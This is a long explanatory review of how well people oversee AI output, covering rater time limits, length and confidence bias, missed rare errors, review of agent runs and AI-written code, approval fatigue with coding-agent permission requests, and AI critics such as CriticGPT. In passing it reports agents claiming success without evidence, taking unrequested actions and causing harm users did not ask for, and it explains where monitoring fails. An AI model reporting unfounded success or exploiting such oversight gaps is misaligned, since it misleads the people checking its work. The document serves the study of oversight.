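A rater may approve a wrong answer because they lack the knowledge to see the fault or because they didn't have time to look for it. A developer can fix a lack of time by paying for more hours, but more hours would not close a real capability gap. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, time alone could explain many of the mistakes. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters had three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a story, so they had to search for the relevant passages and could miss some.

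### What people manage with enough time

People can answer questions about these stories once they have read them. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), who created the *QuALITY* collection, gave annotators 40 seconds to skim or search a story and 5 more to choose among four answers. On half of the questions, most of these annotators chose a wrong answer. Other annotators read whole stories with no time limit. The majority answer among three of them was right on 93.5% of the questions, and on 89.1% of those that most hurried annotators got wrong. The collection somewhat exaggerates the benefit of reading, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right.

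Some of these questions can't be answered by skilful searching alone. When annotators rated how much of a story each question required, about a quarter of the ratings were for at least a third of the text. Reading that much takes about five minutes, so a rater with three minutes could not settle such a question properly, even after opening the story at the right page.

Careful reading doesn't have to take more time per question, though. The untimed annotators spent 50 to 60 minutes on a story and its 20 questions, or two and a half to three minutes a question, about what Wen's raters had. They could do this because they read the story only once for all 20 questions. A developer could get much better verdicts for the same money by giving each rater one long document and many answers about it.

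### When an extra minute or dollar helps

Giving people slightly more time may not make them more accurate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of stories and tested limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. Accuracy hardly changed, and was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, most people answered before their 90 seconds were up, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Accuracy did improve when people saw short excerpts chosen by someone who had read the whole story.

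In an extra minute, a rater can read only about 250 more words of a 3,700-word story, which probably explains the flat result. These experiments tested no time limits between two minutes and unlimited time, so they can't show how much a rater would gain from five or ten minutes. OpenAI gave raters only 45 seconds per solution in a study of whether models can write answers that people find easier to check.

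Extra pay helps when people can do better by trying harder. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, randomly assigned 1,000 online workers to different pay schemes for finding 20 typos planted in a short article. The base payment was 50 cents. Workers offered another dollar for good performance found 1.3 more typos on average, and so did workers who received the extra dollar regardless of performance. Among workers with no bonus, those guaranteed payment for finding just one typo found 1.5 fewer on average. Ho and colleagues suggest that the others worked harder because they feared their work would be rejected. Across four tasks, bonuses improved results only where people who spent longer also did better.

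Most people are much less likely to recognise a mistake about contract law than a typo. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, and typically spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

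Half of the participants knew that they could win a £6 bonus, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. This was a weak test of pay, because the bonus, which nobody won, depended on whether an AI could improve its own answers by imitating the participant's questioning. In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. More time for research can therefore make raters more confident in wrong answers they have approved. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants overseeing a coding agent were also often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

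### Long and confident answers

Longer answers give raters more to check. Suppose 2% of a model's factual claims are false, and a rater can check any claim perfectly but has time for only five. The rater approves an answer unless one of those five is false.

| | Answer with 5 claims | Answer with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer contains an error | 10% | 33% |
| Chance that the rater finds one | 10% | 10% |
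| False-approval rate | 0% | 71% |

The rater's skill and the model's accuracy per claim are the same in both cases, so length alone raises the false-approval rate from zero to 71%. The same arithmetic applies to large code changes.

Longer explanations also make people more confident in an answer, whether or not they have checked it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. Some saw a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, or just a sentence of about nine words giving the model's confidence. People's confidence rose with each increase in length.

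Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often people gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The participants were not specialists and had little knowledge of their own to draw on, so they may have treated length as a sign of expertise.

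An assertive tone has a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowd workers mark the errors and marked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

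A separate group of crowd workers scored the answers for overall quality. These scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but good answers may strike people as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't establish which causes which. The difference in missed errors is better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone. The researchers' own verdicts were not entirely independent, however, and the models date from 2023.

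Evaluators can correct a ranking of models for length with a small change to the statistics. When people choose between answers from models A and B, the evaluator fits

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

The number γ measures how much extra length helps an answer win. The evaluator then ranks the models by strength alone, as if all their answers had been equally long. Chatbot Arena, the website whose comparisons Wen's team used to train a reward model, introduced this kind of "style control" in 2024, and also adjusts for headings, lists and bold type. The correction can be unfair to a model whose longer answers are better because they are more complete. It also changes only the ranking. It doesn't reverse the verdict of a rater who believed a long, false answer, and it can't identify which verdicts were mistaken.

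### When errors are rare

Better models make fewer errors, and this may cause raters to miss a larger share of them. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

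*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects, measured by d′, did not change reliably. How much more evidence they needed is uncertain, because small studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

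A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible has good reason to behave this way. Suppose that answers vary in how suspicious they look, measured in standard deviations above a typical correct answer, and that wrong answers look more suspicious by d′ on average. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the rater makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting an answer only when its suspiciousness exceeds

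d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

As errors become rarer, p falls and the threshold rises. For a rater with a d′ of 1.8, this gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | False-approval rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 18% | 92 |
| 10% | 63% | 1.7% | 63 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.03% | 9.5 |

This rater goes from catching most errors to catching almost none, with no loss of skill. The rater could return to an 18% false-approval rate by treating a missed error as about 100 times worse than a wrongful rejection. In 1,000 answers with ten errors, the rater would then catch about eight of the errors but also reject some 180 correct answers. Real searchers shift less than this calculation suggests. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which miss rates rose from about 10% to between 30% and 40%.

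No experiment appears to have tested the effect on text or code by varying how often errors occur. The nearest equivalent may be checking identity documents. In *You shall not pass*, participants compared faces with photo IDs and made more mistakes on whichever was rarer, matches or mismatches. That is a visual task, however, and raters may behave differently when reading an argument.

The effect may also depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. In some studies they cite, including one on spotting road hazards, the effect disappeared without such feedback. Raters of AI answers often aren't told which of their verdicts were wrong, so they may be less prone to it. But if the effect does carry over, experiments on raters overstate how vigilant people are in practice. About half of the answers in Wen's reading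 task were wrong, as were a quarter of the model's initial answers in Recchia's first experiment. A rater checking a model that errs once in a hundred answers has much less reason to be suspicious.

The remedies psychologists have tried for missed rare targets often fail. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. Developers could similarly plant errors in the answers raters see, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases improved detection no more than a second reader did.

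Raters could also be paid more for catching rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. Raters in Wen's reading task earned $3 for any correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so catching an error paid no better than approving a right answer. A larger reward for caught errors would probably make raters more willing to call an answer wrong, so they would also reject more correct answers.

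Raters may miss some errors simply because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than a new pay scheme.

### Raters' working conditions

There is little evidence of how long commercial raters had for each verdict in 2025 and 2026, and most of it comes from workers' own accounts. In October 2025, The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, published one by a writer who had worked on training data. A timer started with each task, and at first it allowed up to three hours for tasks with several rounds of questions. In that time the writer had to find a suitable image, devise questions about it and write ideal answers, so the limit doesn't show how long anyone spent judging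 a model's work.

Older reports describe much tighter time limits for judging answers. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg investigation of Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini. It says raters sometimes had as little as three minutes. Their instructions said they did not need to check facts rigorously, even though some answers concerned doses of medication. Wen's raters also had three minutes, so the experiment's limit was not unrealistically harsh for that time.

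Raters have also had to judge subjects they don't know. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Android Authority, people who rated Gemini's answers for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, were once told to skip any task that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In late 2024, GlobalLogic stopped allowing this and told them to rate the parts they understood. More time would help such a rater only if it were enough to learn the subject. These reports cover one company and aren't evidence of what is typical now, when developers also hire many specialists.

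### Overseeing an AI grader

Even people who know a subject well may be unsure how to check a large volume of work in it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 people with experience of grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers against sample solutions, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

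Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish and that the AI had saved them no work. One complained, "You still had to read everything". Some also felt frustrated, bored or useless.

The participants then discussed checking only some of the answers, but had different ideas about which. Some would have checked answers given full marks or no marks, where they expected the AI to do worst. One group wanted to find students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and others favoured whatever was quickest or most enjoyable to check. Each choice leaves different errors undetected. For example, someone who looks only for students failed by mistake will miss marks that are too generous. Faas and colleagues did not count how many of the AI's errors anyone caught, so we can't tell from their workshops which approach works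 best.

One participant wanted to start with the answers about which the AI was least confident. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this. On their measure, the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Sorting by confidence would therefore help raters with little time check the answers that are more likely to be wrong first, but it would also put the model's most confident mistakes at the end of the queue, where a rater with 20 minutes would never reach them.

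## Can people check long agent runs and large code changes?

When people check a chatbot's work, they usually have only its answer to check. An AI agent takes many steps to do a task, such as booking a table or repairing a program, and its final message only describes what it did. The full record of its reasoning, commands, tool results and edits is called a trajectory. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs by web-browsing agents that range from a handful of steps to hundreds.

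Failures in such runs are easy to overlook because the only sign of one may be a screenshot from the middle of the run. An agent may buy the right product but add a warranty nobody asked for, or it may report success without evidence. An agent can also do everything right and still not finish the task because a login page stops it. Rosset and colleagues therefore grade each run in two ways. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process score is the share of points the agent earned for doing each part well.

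Reviewers with little time tend to start with the agent's own summary. Scientists interviewed for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) sometimes judged whether a model's code was right by reading the model's own explanation of it. This is circular, because a model that has misunderstood the task can write the wrong program and an explanation that matches it.

### A repair that misses one case

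Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, give an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Programmers using Django can search a database for records based on whether a field is empty, by setting an option called "isnull" to True or False. The agent's task was to make Django reject any other value.

The agent found the right part of the code and added a check that raises an error if the value is not in the pair (True, False). It also wrote a test for the new behaviour. A reviewer would see the right file, an explicit check and a test that matches the request. But Python, the language Django is written in, treats 1 as equal to True and 0 as equal to False, so the check gives these results:

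| Value supplied | Should Django accept it? | Does the agent's check accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes |
| False | Yes | Yes |
| "yes" | No | No |
| 2 | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | No | Yes |

Any test that tries a word or the number 2 will pass, but the project's official test, which the agent did not see, fails. To catch the fault, a reviewer has to know this quirk of Python or happen to try 1 or 0. Reading more of the trajectory probably wouldn't help, because if the agent overlooked the number 1, the trajectory has no step about it.

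Omissions like this were the most common fault in the 154 runs by GPT-5.4 that Guo and colleagues studied. Of these runs, 101 failed the official tests, 76 of them because something was missing. The researchers then had six AI models review the agents' work. The smallest model, shown only the code change, accepted all nine omissions in a trial set. Another model read the whole trajectory and caught only 17% of omissions. When given organised notes on what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty changes but also rejected 86% of the good ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

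The reviewers did far better when they had the results of the official tests, and two of them judged all 122 remaining runs correctly. But those tests also defined the right answer, so this shows little more than that the models could use decisive test results when they had them. When the researchers replaced the official tests with automatic checks and tests written by AI, the system caught 76% of the faulty changes but rejected 66% of the good ones.

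### What people agree on when they read a run

The failed runs of web-searching agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers considered reading whole runs too slow, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 suggest where the errors were and then had people check its suggestions.

With this kind of help, people spend minutes on each run. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) checked errors that an AI judge had flagged. They averaged about 20 minutes per run on one set of tasks and 30 on another that involved data analysis. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers of industrial agents also had an AI's assessment and took 8 to 12 minutes. These times don't show how long an unaided reader would need to find the same errors, or how many errors both the AI and the person missed.

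People agree well on whether an agent finished its task. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students read the instructions, the actions and the screenshots of agents that work across several computer applications. Two students independently gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. Some of that agreement is luck, which researchers remove with a measure called kappa:

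κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this study it was between 0.77 and 0.88.

People agree much less on where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the step that caused each of about 1,000 failures. Pairs of students chose exactly the same step 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. The students knew that each run had failed and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people inspected each step and marked the errors, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.54.

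Some of this disagreement is about interpretation. If an agent misreads a file at step 12 and ignores a warning at step 40, either mistake could reasonably count as the cause of the failure, so these figures aren't error rates. A developer who wants to reward good steps in training needs to find the exact step, but someone who only has to accept or reject the result doesn't.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports higher agreement, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 on its main labels for failed runs by coding agents. However, both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They reviewed the complete trajectory and could change anything, but a shared draft can lead two people to the same mistake. TRAJDEBUG counted a step as wrong only if all three annotators said so, which excludes doubtful errors but also discards any real error that only one annotator noticed.

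None of these studies compared people who read whole runs with people who saw only the results of the same runs. The high agreement on outcomes therefore can't show that checking the outcome catches more errors than reading the whole run.

### AI judges of research agents

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) used planted errors to measure how well AI models judge research agents, which search for information and write long reports with citations. A model inserted one failure into each of a set of existing runs and reports, leaving the rest unchanged, and two people confirmed that the failure was there. Each AI judge then scored the original and the altered version separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

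The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning failures, 54.5% of tool-use failures and 47.5% of final-report failures. Random scores would succeed about half the time, but giving both versions the same score counted as a failure. Some of the weaker judges had success rates close to zero, which suggests that they usually noticed no difference between the versions. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

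Judging one step at a time worked better than judging a whole run. With step-by-step judging, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning failures rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24% to 55%. A single bad step affects the score of a long run less than it affects its own score. Whole-run judging was better for problems such as drifting off topic, which can't be seen in any single step.

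The gain from judging single steps would be smaller in practice, because the researchers knew which step they had altered. A supervisor who doesn't know this would have to judge every step, and false alarms add up. The coding agents in *Failure as a Process* took about 35 steps per run. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps, it will raise at least one false alarm in about half of flawless runs of that length (1 − 0.98³⁵ = 51%).

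### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers normally submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. There is little controlled evidence on how many bugs people find in AI-written pull requests. The students in Wen and colleagues' study judged short, self-contained programs, which are much simpler than a change to a large existing system.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, came close to filling the gap. They planted faults in four short Python files and tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed them. People had originally written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but did not read them more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped. The researchers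 did not count how many faults anyone found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, which is still planned. Developers will review AI-written changes either alone or with the prompt, a short summary, or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers will count the defects found and the false alarms, which would show whether reading the full record is worth the time.

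METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and nearly all the changes had passed an automatic grader based on the projects' tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

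Some refusals were for untidy code or for ignoring a project's conventions, rather than for wrong answers. In other cases the change did not solve the problem or broke something else, so careful reading found faults that the tests had missed. METR had no independent way to find bugs in the changes that the maintainers approved, so it could not measure how many they overlooked. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments.

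Even professionals often disagree about whether a code change is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an older study in which 35 developers assessed 189 automatically generated repairs, with five independent verdicts on each. All five verdicts matched for 62% of the repairs, the rate expected if each developer were right 91% of the time and their mistakes were independent. Later tests showed that several repairs accepted in earlier assessments had been labelled wrongly.

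### Larger changes

AI-written code changes tend to be larger than others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the median pull request was 66 lines if labelled as AI-written and 41 lines otherwise. In the time it takes to read 41 lines, a reviewer working at the same speed could read only about 62% of the larger change.

For *MLOps-Bench* (2026), five people carried out 20 reviews of agents' work on machine-learning systems, covering 80,698 lines in total, or about 4,000 per review. Khojah's participants had up to ten minutes for files of about 77 lines. At that pace, an average review here would take almost nine hours. Two reviewers independently accepted eight of the ten changes and disagreed about the other two, which a third person then accepted. Since all ten changes were ultimately judged correct, we can't tell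 from this exercise whether the reviewers would have caught a faulty one.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first, and they gave more weight to a change's size than to the usual clues about its author. These habits are self-reported, so testing the effect of size would require an experiment that hides the same bug in a short and a long change and compares how often reviewers find it.

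### When code arrives 45 times faster

The total amount of code matters even if each change stays small. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These are the company's own figures about a product it sells. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but they indicate how much there is to read.

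Suppose an engineer spent one hour a day in 2024 reading all the code a colleague wrote. At the same reading speed, this would now take 45 hours a day. Eight hours of reading would cover 18% of the code, and one hour would cover 2%.

Reading everything still wouldn't keep the number of undetected faults where it was. Say the colleague used to write 100 faults a year and the reviewer caught half, so that 50 got through. This table shows what share of faults review would have to catch for the number getting through to stay at 50:

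| Faults per line, compared with 2024 | Faults written | Share that review must catch |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4,500 | 98.9% |
| One-tenth | 450 | 88.9% |
| One forty-fifth | 100 | 50% |

So review has to become far better as well as faster, unless AI writes much cleaner code than people did. The calculation treats all code alike, but much of it may be tests or short-lived experiments, where faults do little harm.

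He and colleagues studied how a company adjusted to a smaller increase. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. They approved about half without comment, as before.

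The share of pull requests with written human comments fell, but their number rose. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 at the end of the period. The number with written human comments rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without them rose from 61 to 245.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not increase, and programmers did not fix AI-written changes unusually often in the following two weeks. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But he and his colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects, because a flaw nobody has noticed doesn't lead to a reversal.

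Figures from open-source projects look worse at first sight. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found no review for 61% of them and only AI reviews for 59% of the rest, which leaves about 16% of the total with any human reviewer.

But many of those projects may review little of anyone's work. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's, according to counts published by Duma and colleagues. Comments such as "looks good to me" counted as human review in both groups. The main difference was in what the reviewers wrote. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's work.

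### Sampling, tests and AI reviewers

An organisation that can't read everything can read a random sample. If a reviewer examines n randomly chosen changes and finds no faults, there is 95% confidence that the share of faulty changes is below about

3 / (n × share of faulty changes the reviewer would catch)

A reviewer who catches every fault and finds none in a sample of 300 changes can conclude that fewer than 1% of all changes are faulty. If the reviewer would catch only half of the faulty changes, that limit rises to 2%. The sample size needed barely depends on the amount of code, so sampling remains practical as volume grows. However, it measures the overall quality of the code and doesn't catch faults outside the sample.

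Reviewing the riskiest work first could prevent more harm, if someone can tell which work is riskiest. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that audit medical records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% reliability, which still leaves almost a quarter of cases wrong, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of checking. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and data services.

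Tests take little effort to run at any volume, but they can pass wrong code and reject correct code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) inspected 212 AI-written changes by hand and found that passing a project's tests did not guarantee correct code. The models studied included GPT-4o, which is now old. OpenAI warns that programmers often write tests for one particular change, and these can reject a different solution that works just as well.

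At He's company, AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Two tests from October 2026 examined what such reviewers catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used 1,800 review tasks based on bugs that people had found. Newer models found more of these bugs than older ones but still missed over 20%. That figure excludes bugs that people had also missed.

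*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) covers 265 code changes that had introduced security flaws. Claude Sonnet 5 found 59% of the flaws, Grok 4.6 found 78%, and all the tested agents combined found 91%. Combining reviewers also produces more comments for people to go through. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly smaller share than they adopted from human reviewers. Separate experiments test whether AI comments help human reviewers find more errors.

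### Approving an agent's requests

People also supervise agents during a run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see many such requests stop paying attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything automatically. They may reject plans more often because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because they want something different.

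The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, at some point in each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue may not explain all of that drop, because people who approve without reading also reach 50 requests sooner. The low-prevalence effect could also contribute, since the testers had seen a long run of harmless requests. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not hurt them, and programmers might be more careful with their own files.

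An automatic check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%) and missed 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised detection only to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the automatic check's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the check missed were also unusually hard for people to spot.

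Anthropic ran this study on a feature it was promoting, and the published results don't include how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocks too much would also catch most dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. However, users had chosen their own mode, and another AI model graded the harm.

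Many users had already stopped reviewing every request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious damage. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users then see fewer requests, and a larger share of those requests deserve a refusal. If people had been missing bad requests partly because they were rare, the change should make them more alert, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

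## Do AI critiques help raters find more errors?

A rater who can't read everything can ask an AI model which parts to check. In the simplest kind of assisted evaluation, a model reads an answer and lists possible flaws, and the rater decides which are real. The critic can be a separate model or the one that wrote the answer. The method relies on the idea that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

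*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. ChatGPT had to write a program that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. Its program checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir", which gives these results:

| File requested | Is it in the safe folder? | Does the program open it? |
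|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Yes | Yes |
| /private/passwords.txt | No | No |
| /safedir_old/passwords.txt | No | Yes |

A rater who tried only the first two files would approve the program. CriticGPT's critique was that someone could get past the check by giving another folder a similar name. The rater can test this in a minute by trying one such name, instead of searching for any possible error.

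The rest of the critique was less useful. CriticGPT also flagged symbolic links, which redirect from one location to another, but its suggested replacement function would fix only the problem with names. It also flagged the program for opening files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated the severity of some of the issues it raised.

### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI had tried the method two years earlier in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), where raters looked for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. When they also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, they reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

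Raters might have reported more flaws only because they believed bad critiques. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. If the published margins are one standard error, the true improvement could be between about 4 and 32 points.

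The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the flaws raters reported, and considered 73% valid when raters had worked alone and 71% when raters had seen critiques. Valid reports rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. So critiques helped raters find more real flaws without making each report much less reliable, but raters also made more false complaints.

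### CriticGPT's catches and false alarms

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from those ratings. Training for approval in this way could have taught it to write critiques that only sound good. The planted bugs reduced that risk, because the contractors knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

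McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to the difficulty of the bugs and the contractors' unfamiliarity with some software libraries.

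CriticGPT had an advantage on planted bugs because it had trained on similar ones. On ChatGPT's naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' critiques 63% of the time. But a person had already caught every bug in that set, so these bugs were easier to find than the planted ones. Neither test measures how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people overlook.

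In another experiment, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly without code, that one rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference may come from which answers CriticGPT flagged, rather than from its explanations. In the other 76% of cases, people read the critique but did not think the reported problem made the answer much worse.

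Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

Contractors wrote much more thorough critiques with CriticGPT than alone, but these were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added any, so the combined critiques had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They still had more of both than critiques by people working alone.

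These results concern lists of bugs, but approval training uses verdicts, and finding more bugs does not guarantee better verdicts. OpenAI tested verdicts by giving contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between them and could not run the code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. A critic given more computing power might have helped, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce correct solutions to these problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

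### Working with an unreliable assistant

A rater can also question a model instead of reading a ready-made critique. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had non-experts answer multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from exams and others were about stories from the QuALITY dataset, which participants had five minutes to consult.

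| Share of questions answered correctly | Exams | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

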